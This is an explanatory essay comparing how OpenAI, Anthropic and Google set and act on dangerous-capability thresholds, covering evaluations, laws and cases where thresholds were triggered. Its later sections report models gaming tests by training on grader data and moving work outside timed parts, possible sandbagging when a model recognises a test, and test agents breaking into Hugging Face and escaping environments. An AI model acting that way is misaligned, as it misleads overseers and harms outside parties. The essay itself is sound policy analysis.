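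OpenAI is less definite about when a model has crossed a threshold than about what it will do in response. It chooses scores on automated tests in advance as "indicative thresholds". An internal Safety Advisory Group then considers all the evidence and can ask for deeper testing. The group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI sets no numerical buffer, but it treats any one test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better elicitation may reveal more. It also starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold.

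Before April 2025 the framework also had Low and Medium levels. OpenAI removed them because they had played no part in how it carried out the policy. It could instead have made them useful by attaching responses that took little effort, as Google later did with its lower levels. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure more sensible than the old one, but objects that the framework is weak as a commitment because OpenAI generally does not state how sure it must be that safeguards work.

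OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its forthcoming model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later confirmed the Critical designation. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company promised a broader framework covering both training and release. Most of the existing document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI had apparently not published the new version by early December.

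Some of the new rules were already in force. Automated monitors watch OpenAI's more capable models whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning or testing. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Unlike the review of a model's test scores, this rule has a deadline and a default action.

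### Anthropic's argued risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8. It has four thresholds:

| Threshold | When a model crosses it |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | It can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage |
| New chemical and biological weapons | It can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need |
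| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily and give it wide access, and it has enough autonomy and capacity for deception that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automated research in key fields | It can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of leading researchers |

The threshold for misaligned AI depends on how people use a model as well as on its abilities. A company could therefore cross it by giving an existing model access to more sensitive systems, and go back below it by withdrawing that access.

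Anthropic's earlier policies were more like a conventional alert scale. From 2023 the company used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a list of required controls. Version 1.0 also called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method). In its 2024 review, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It dropped the figure that October and also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.

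In February 2026, Version 3.0 extended this approach to safeguards. Anthropic had found lists of controls for future models too rigid, so it now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the evidence on what Anthropic's models can do and how well the safeguards work. It also covers whether Anthropic thinks it has crossed a threshold and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic now uses the ASL labels only to describe existing safeguards.

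A written argument can consider evidence that preset tests don't cover, but it is much harder to check than a score. Anyone with the data can confirm that a volcano had 30 earthquakes in a day, but whether an argument for safety is "strong" is a matter of opinion. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the decision. Outside review is required if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review at other times.

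### Measuring AI's effect on AI research

All three companies have a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because a company past that point might have little time to react to anything else. Anthropic will consider its threshold crossed if either of two conditions holds:

1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning no more than about five times the cost of the humans.
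2. AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at double the earlier rate, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

The second condition has two baselines, the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it observed over at least three generations of models before AI helped much.

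Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold. Doubling the rate is also different from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort may not produce twice the progress.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified what happens if AI helps a great deal but overall progress does not speed up. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI restores the old rate, then AI accounts for half of all progress, but the company has not met the second condition. Anthropic's reason is that progress might continue at the same pace. That is a fair way to define runaway acceleration, but the company would still depend heavily on AI's work, and staff would still have to check that work for errors or sabotage.

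OpenAI's threshold for its Critical level is much higher. A model would have to act as a superhuman research scientist or, for several months, produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. A company whose rate of progress had tripled could meet Anthropic's second condition but not OpenAI's fivefold one. Google gives no number and refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

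OpenAI calls the fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator. After three months at that pace, a company would have made 15 months of progress by 2024 standards, so this measure warns late, as waiting for shallow magma under Auckland would. Anthropic can act on expected acceleration, which helps, but it admits that the threshold has been difficult to define and suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

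### The three frameworks compared

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves the level | Early warning tests, expert assessments and other evidence | Preset scores on automated tests, followed by a judgement on all the evidence | An argued assessment, with no preset scores |
| Margin | An alert threshold below each critical level, size not stated | No numerical buffer; work on safeguards starts when a crossing looks likely | No numerical buffer since 2024 |
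| Who decides | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Chief executive or delegate, advised by an internal group; the board can reverse | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and trust must also approve if comparison with rivals is a major part of the case |
| Is the response fixed in advance? | The process is, but most safeguards are not | Broadly for High; a halt for Critical until standards exist | Minimum safeguards for weapons; delay only in certain competitive situations |
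| Stand-down | None for a model; alert thresholds and recommended security can change | None based on retesting; safeguards can be weaker if a rival's are | None based on retesting; one commitment to delay ends if Anthropic loses its lead |

None of the companies says what new evidence would return a model to a lower level. This matters even when new models come out every few months, because a false alarm can restrict legitimate biology or security research for as long as the safeguards stay in place.

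The companies say they may relax their safeguards because of competitors. OpenAI may do so if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google can also consider competitors' models when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

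The break-even rule helps explain the logic, because a less effective response is justified only at a higher probability of harm. Suppose strong safeguards avert 80% of the loss when only one company has a dangerous model, but 10% when criminals can use a rival's model instead. The break-even probability is eight times as high in the second case. Each company's calculation may be correct, but every company that relaxes its safeguards makes the others' less useful.

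### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which implied pausing if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy separated plans Anthropic will carry out alone from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

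Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote in the policy that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

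Another argument for the change is that when crossing a threshold is very burdensome, a company has a strong incentive to conclude that its model has not crossed it. US volcanologists described a milder form of this pressure when a higher alert level would have meant rerouting flights or staffing a 24-hour watch. The pressure is most dangerous when the evidence is ambiguous. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

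Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to write a detailed case on the model's risk of sabotage. The company had already promised to write such reports for all clearly more capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold. This was a good solution because staff had less to gain from a favourable verdict when they had to do the work either way. A requirement to halt is much harder to separate from the verdict. Removing that requirement makes it easier for staff to report that a model is dangerous, but it also allows the company to continue even if it agrees with them.

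Chris Painter of METR raised a related objection in *TIME* when version 3.0 came out. He said that without thresholds that could halt development, danger might grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The timing also supports the critics. A commitment to pause is easy to make while models are weak, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment just as it was struggling to rule out that a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic was also one of the sixteen companies that promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds.

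Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may resume earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

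These conditions leave out the case that worries Anthropic most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. They also apply only to models past the automated research threshold, so a model that could help make a new biological weapon would not trigger either one. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but any company can do that, so the clarification does not restore the old commitment.

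Anthropic is probably right that a long pause by one company would do little to reduce the total risk if its rivals kept going. The argument is weaker against shorter or narrower responses, such as delaying one release for a few weeks, which would set the company back much less and still give outsiders a clear signal.

### What European and American laws require

A law could deal with the competitive problem by binding every developer at once, but existing laws do this only partly. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

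The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that none of their models has reached, and estimate when their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. They must also include a safety margin, in case tests don't bring out a model's full capabilities or the model is later improved. If the risk is unacceptable by their own criteria, they must address it before proceeding. The code requires several things that the company frameworks treat as optional, but each company still chooses its own tiers and the size of the margin.

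California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must publish a safety framework that includes their capability thresholds, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

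SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic deals with such legal definitions in separate compliance documents, so a model could fall under a legal definition without reaching any threshold in a company's main policy.

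SB 53 requires companies to follow their published frameworks, so they can no longer quietly ignore a threshold, though they can still change one if they publish their reasons. The law may also encourage companies to set vague thresholds, because a promise to halt at a particular score is easier to enforce than a promise to use judgement.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, creates a state office to oversee developers and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits this ban. Neither state's law specifies a capability level at which a company has to stop.

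Three major proposals from members of the US Congress in late 2026 would go further, setting up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how quickly capabilities grow. Any of these proposals would take part of the decision away from the company that profits from the model. None had become law by early December.

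### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, asked all leading developers to accept common limits. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Like Anthropic, OpenAI argues that without common limits a cautious company would fall behind, and it says that its own pause in September hurt its competitive position.

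OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely words or word fragments. Developers can measure perplexity during training, and if they all used the same text, outsiders could compare the results. But perplexity doesn't measure whether a model can make a weapon or evade oversight, and tools or further training can make a model much more dangerous without improving its score. Perplexity would work better as a trigger for closer testing than as a measure of danger.

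The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the actual concern. However, Constantin notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, since OpenAI accepts that developers should have to prove that their safeguards work before going further. But a developer could endorse the proposal today without changing its plans.

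A version with numbers and an independent checker could still affect what Anthropic does in practice. The company has promised to delay if it has strong evidence that all of its competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures, but it currently has no reliable way to get that evidence.

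## What AI capability tests can and cannot rule out

All these thresholds depend on capability evaluations, which do for AI developers roughly what seismometers do for volcanologists. Errors in a test can make a model look weaker than it is, which leads to missed warnings, or stronger, which leads to false alarms. The score alone doesn't show which kind of error is larger.

### Weak elicitation

Testers usually limit how many tokens (words or word fragments) a model can read and write while it works on a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studied how this limit affects hacking tests by measuring each model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours a skilled person would need) that the model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon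 from about 2 hours to 14. A low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so testers may record a failure when the model only needed more tokens. No model could finish one simulated attack, about 20 hours' work for an expert, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

A model's test results also depend on the software tools it is given. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had to make a piece of code run faster. With the standard tools, Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster, just short of the 200 times that Anthropic equates with eight hours of human work. With experimental tools, it made the code 427 times faster, well past the 300 times that Anthropic equates with 40 hours. Refusals can also hide an ability, so OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, according to passages quoted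 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Giving a model more compute during a test doesn't always raise its score much. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models ten times the usual compute budget on a set of hard mathematics problems, and scores rose by about 12 percentage points. On medical questions, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added only 0.3 points.

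Weak elicitation leads to missed warnings, but a test can also cause false alarms by being too generous. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers per attempt, counted a problem as solved if any of them was right, and in half the runs told the model whether each answer was correct. Someone breaking into a computer gets similar feedback, because the break-in either works or doesn't, but someone trying to make a biological weapon may wait weeks to learn that a step has failed.

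### Leaked answers and saturated tests

A model that saw the test questions during training may remember the answers and look more capable than it is. Models can also inflate their scores during the test. In one forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the data the grader would use and trained on it. In another task, it moved the work outside the part being timed. Anthropic excluded these runs and had people check the top scores. If nobody had noticed, the scores could have caused a false alarm.

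Unpublished questions reduce the risk that a model has memorized the answers. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, tested Mythos Preview on an unpublished RNA design task that 57 skilled people had also tried. On average the model did better than three-quarters of them, a result that memorization can't explain.

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on laboratory troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Until then, companies could point to models' poor scores on such tests as evidence of safety. A high score removes that evidence, but it doesn't show that the model can help make a weapon. A developer that responds whenever it cannot rule out that ability will raise false alarms once its tests are saturated, while one that relies on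 staff impressions instead may miss a model that has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic tried to get around saturation by combining hundreds of tests into one index and measuring how fast its models were improving. For models up to Mythos Preview, the recent rate of improvement was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the analysts split the period. The company's threshold for automated research concerns AI doubling the pace of progress, and these estimates fall on both sides of a doubling. They were uncertain partly because few tests were hard enough for the new model.

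Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The conclusion rested partly on statements from the staff responsible for the advances, who said they had made them without significant AI help. Anthropic called these statements its most direct evidence and the evidence it could least support in public.

### Too few tasks

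Hard, realistic tasks are expensive to write, so many tests contain only a few. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the margin of error fell from 4.4 times the estimated time horizon to 2.3 times. With an estimate of five hours, the true figure could have been as high as 22 hours before the change and 11.5 hours after it.

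A few failures also rule out less than they seem to. If a model fails all 31 long tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 9%, at the usual 95% confidence level and assuming the tasks are independent. An attacker with ten attempts at that rate would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. If the model failed all of only 12 tasks, the number in the mathematics test above, its true rate could be as high as 22%.

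Small samples can cause errors in either direction, and so can the statistical model used to convert test results into a time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate. METR (2026) found that most reasonable changes to its own model would lower recent estimates for 50% success, but that these changes often raised the estimates for 80% success. A developer whose threshold uses the 50% estimate would therefore risk false alarms, while one using the 80% estimate could miss a crossing.

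### The gap between a test and real harm

Most tests are easier than the real task, so a high score can overstate the danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that came closer to the real task. For eight weeks in mid-2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and the other half had only the internet.

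Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More AI users succeeded at cell culture (69% compared with 55%), but that difference could have been due to chance. They also tended to get further through the steps. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. A company relying on the virology questions alone would probably have overestimated how much these models helped novices.

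However, the trial did not show that AI was useless, because so few people finished that the results were compatible with anything from a large reduction in completions to 2.6 times as many. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by about 40%, but it could not rule out that AI had no effect. METR, which helped run the trial, warns that such studies may underestimate the danger because many participants are slow to learn how to use AI well. For example, two in five never uploaded an image. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that AI helped novices substantially on biology tasks done entirely at a computer.

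The same pattern appears within Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview. The company had stated in advance what result on each test it would consider notable:

| Test | Notable result | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.574 |
| Two long virology tasks done by the model | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Experts' rating of the model's help | Median of 2 out of 4 | 2 |
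| Biologists writing a full laboratory protocol with the model's help | Fewer than 1.8 critical errors out of 18 | 4.3 |

The model reached the notable level on every test except writing a protocol, the test closest to real work. Even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, and kept strong safeguards in place. The protocol trial was also small. People using Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three.

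A further source of missed warnings is that some models can recognise a test and may behave differently or deliberately underperform in it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated, so Anthropic based this conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that survey closely.

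The key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have chosen the same answer. Even if everyone had chosen it, someone who needed to act at a 5% chance could not have told whether the employees' estimates were above or below that level.

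When Anthropic surveyed staff about whether a model met a capability threshold, five employees initially gave a higher answer than the others. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly, so METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, and expected Anthropic to correct this. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation. Anthropic had also told staff at the start of the survey that it was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out. All of this made a missed warning more likely.

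METR also thought the argument left out an important possibility. If AI did all the engineering and ran and analysed all the experiments while people chose the direction, progress could accelerate enormously without full automation.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. Evidence from public use is valuable, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release a model. By the time METR published its review in May, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

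Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with staff, but this time it reported them unchanged. This was an improvement because readers could see the disagreement and judge it for themselves.

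### What a clean result is worth

The value of a test result depends on how likely a crossing was beforehand and how often the test misses one. The following numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often capability evaluations miss a dangerous ability. Suppose that 5% of models at some stage of development have crossed a threshold. A test detects 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of the rest (its specificity). Compare it with a test that has the same specificity but a sensitivity of only 60%. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

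| Test and result | Models with the ability | Models without it | Chance that a model with this result has the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, positive | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 90% sensitivity, clean | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |
| 60% sensitivity, positive | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| 60% sensitivity, clean | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

About two in three positive results from the better test are still wrong, because so few models have the ability. A clean result is good enough if it puts the chance that the model is dangerous below the break-even probability, the point at which safeguards become worthwhile. If that probability is 1%, only a clean result from the better test is good enough.

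Under a precautionary trigger at that 1%, a developer with the better test would restrict the 140 models that tested positive, 95 of them unnecessarily. With the weaker test, no result could clear a model, so the developer would restrict all 1,000, 950 of them unnecessarily. These extra restrictions give the developer a reason to improve a poor test. If the developer instead cleared every model that tested negative, it would release 20 of the 50 dangerous models without safeguards when using the weaker test.

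A test can become inadequate as models improve. If the starting probability that a model has crossed the threshold rises from 5% to 20%, a clean result from the better test leaves a 2.7% chance that it has. Getting that chance below 1% would require a sensitivity of about 96%, compared with about 83% when the starting probability was 5%.

A company could therefore say it "cannot rule out" a capability after a positive result that implies a 32% chance of it, or after a weak test finds nothing but leaves a 2.3% chance. Level 2 at Whakaari is ambiguous in the same way, because it can mean either heightened unrest or broken instruments. Outsiders would learn much more from a rough probability and the reasons for it.

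*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda endorsed by more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials, noted that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. When the group met again in May 2026, it concluded that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. By then several developers had reported that their tests no longer ruled out a high risk of biological misuse. A model's failure on an easy task is still reassuring, but the most advanced models now rarely fail such tasks.

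### Better evidence

Several tests together can rule out a capability more reliably than one weak test. In the example, if a second test with 60% sensitivity also found nothing, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold would fall from 2.3% to about 1%. A third negative result would reduce it to about 0.5%. But at least one of the three tests would give a false alarm for 27% of harmless models. Combining tests only works if they fail for different reasons. If all three use the same low token limit, they may all miss the same ability, much as one communications fault affected three of the stations behind the false Nevada earthquake alert. A useful combination might include an automated test, expert judgement, a trial with human participants and monitoring of real use.

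Testers can find a suitable token limit by raising it in stages. AISI and the security company Irregular looked for the budget at which each success costs least, which avoids wasting money on hopeless attempts. But to rule out a danger, testers should keep raising the limit until the model stops solving harder tasks, because a wealthy attacker may pay more per success. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends using a few realistic tasks in which people help the model past incidental obstacles such as refusals and broken software. This gives a better idea of the most a model can do, but failure on so few tasks is weak evidence that the model lacks a capability.

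Trials with human participants are the best available check on whether test scores translate into real help. The laboratory trial surprised most experts, and several lowered their estimates of the risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after the forecasters saw the trial's results. The forecasters also saw each other's forecasts, so the convergence can't be attributed to the results alone.

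Outside testers can find errors that a company has missed or has little reason to look for, as METR did, but the terms of the review matter. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, though it did not do so or remove anything. For a later pilot with several companies, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that participants had no right to approve the published report, although the pilot was not designed to hold them firmly to account. Time can also limit the findings. Outside researchers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights. They had too little time to run many experiments, so the result was a lower bound. Outside review also remains largely optional, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 Risk Report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk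 Report* (2026).

### When to test again

A clean result applies only to the model and tools that the developer tested. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models on hacking tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November estimate. If a company tests every six months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.7 between tests at the slower rate and 2.4 at the faster one. With a larger token limit, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper over the past year. If the 4.7-month trend were also 60% steeper, the horizon would roughly quadruple between tests.

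A better rule is to repeat the tests after a set amount of growth in capability, with a maximum time between them. A company that tests each time the horizon grows by half would test about every 12 weeks if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, and about every 7 or 8 weeks on the steeper trend. Quick automated tests could show when to run the expensive ones. The maximum interval is still necessary because users can develop better tools for a model months after its release.

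Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for a trial with human participants. Four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running. In medicine, half of all randomised trials of AI tested models that were at least 21 months old, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, but METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. It proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model. It also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because building them can take months.

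Testing twice a year is reasonable only if the company can still act on a bad result. It can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back published weights, so it has to test a model before publishing its weights.

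## What happened when AI thresholds were triggered

Between March 2025 and November 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that a model had reached a trigger, or that they could no longer rule this out. There are too few cases to calculate percentages like those for volcano alerts, so it is better to go through them one at a time.

### The first triggers

In the earliest case, Google reported in its March 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview that the model had passed the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks (quoted in Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*). The model had not reached the critical level, at which it could make high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper. Google thought a revised model might reach that level within a few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards and began putting a response plan in place.

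Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro later reached the alert threshold too, according to the model card passage in ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor but still below the critical level, and Google kept its safeguards in place. Google had only said that crossing the critical level was possible, so these results don't prove its forecast wrong. But the same notice has applied to at least three models of increasing ability, and outsiders can't tell from it how much closer the danger has come, as with the long yellow alert at Campi Flegrei.

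Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections as a precaution, when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. It had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it said it could no longer clearly rule this out, although it had done so for earlier models. Its tests had found "substantially increased risk" in some parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon. Newman and colleagues describe the protections as including defences against theft of the model's weights and against universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that reliably get around a model's refusals. Anthropic called the step provisional, but it soon replaced Opus 4 with stronger models and had little reason to find out whether Opus 4 had needed the protections.

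Declaring a threshold does not guarantee that the response works. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retrospectively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". Measuring how promptly Anthropic declared thresholds would not have revealed this failure.

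In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI described the safeguards it was preparing. The first trigger came the next month, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with High safeguards but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it released the first model it "treated as" High in cybersecurity. With that wording, OpenAI committed to the safeguards for that level without claiming that the model had the capability.

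All three companies went ahead with these releases. A precautionary trigger is easiest to accept when it adds safeguards but still allows the product to be sold.

### Mythos Preview and the missing cyber threshold

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. In tests without human help, the model had found and exploited zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic offered it only to partner organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work.

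This was a much stronger response than ASL-3, but no threshold required it. Anthropic said in a system card footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had no threshold for cyberattacks. Earlier, after seeing signs of strong abilities during training, staff had also improvised a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before employees could use it widely, which Anthropic had never done before.

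The case shows that a company can act well without a tripwire. But Anthropic had also never said what would justify ending the restriction, so when it released a safer version in June, outsiders had no published standard for checking the decision. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

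Anthropic also left cyberattacks out of the main threats in its August 2026 Risk Report. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to include, but still finds the omission odd. The omission is hard to defend after April, when Anthropic considered the danger serious enough to keep its best model off the market for about two months.

### The Hugging Face incident

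Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In the summer of 2026, it detected and contained an AI agent that had broken into its systems. The week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Staff had been testing the models on a set of hacking tasks and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse such work.

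OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI later ran tests that led it to believe those safeguards would have prevented the attack. Its monitoring had focused on the uses of AI it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models used tools.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also seen models escape from test environments. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, mostly by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Dan Shipper, who heads the company Every, told Axios that researchers were worried because the problem was apparently older and more widespread than they had first thought. His account is second-hand, but the institute's count is consistent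 with it.

Hugging Face had no warning before the attack, so for the company this was clearly a missed event. It is less clear that OpenAI's threshold failed. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, so it knew the model was good at hacking. But most of the safeguards for High apply only at release, and this attack came from an internal test. The failure resembles the one at Whakaari in 2019, where tours continued despite a raised alert level.

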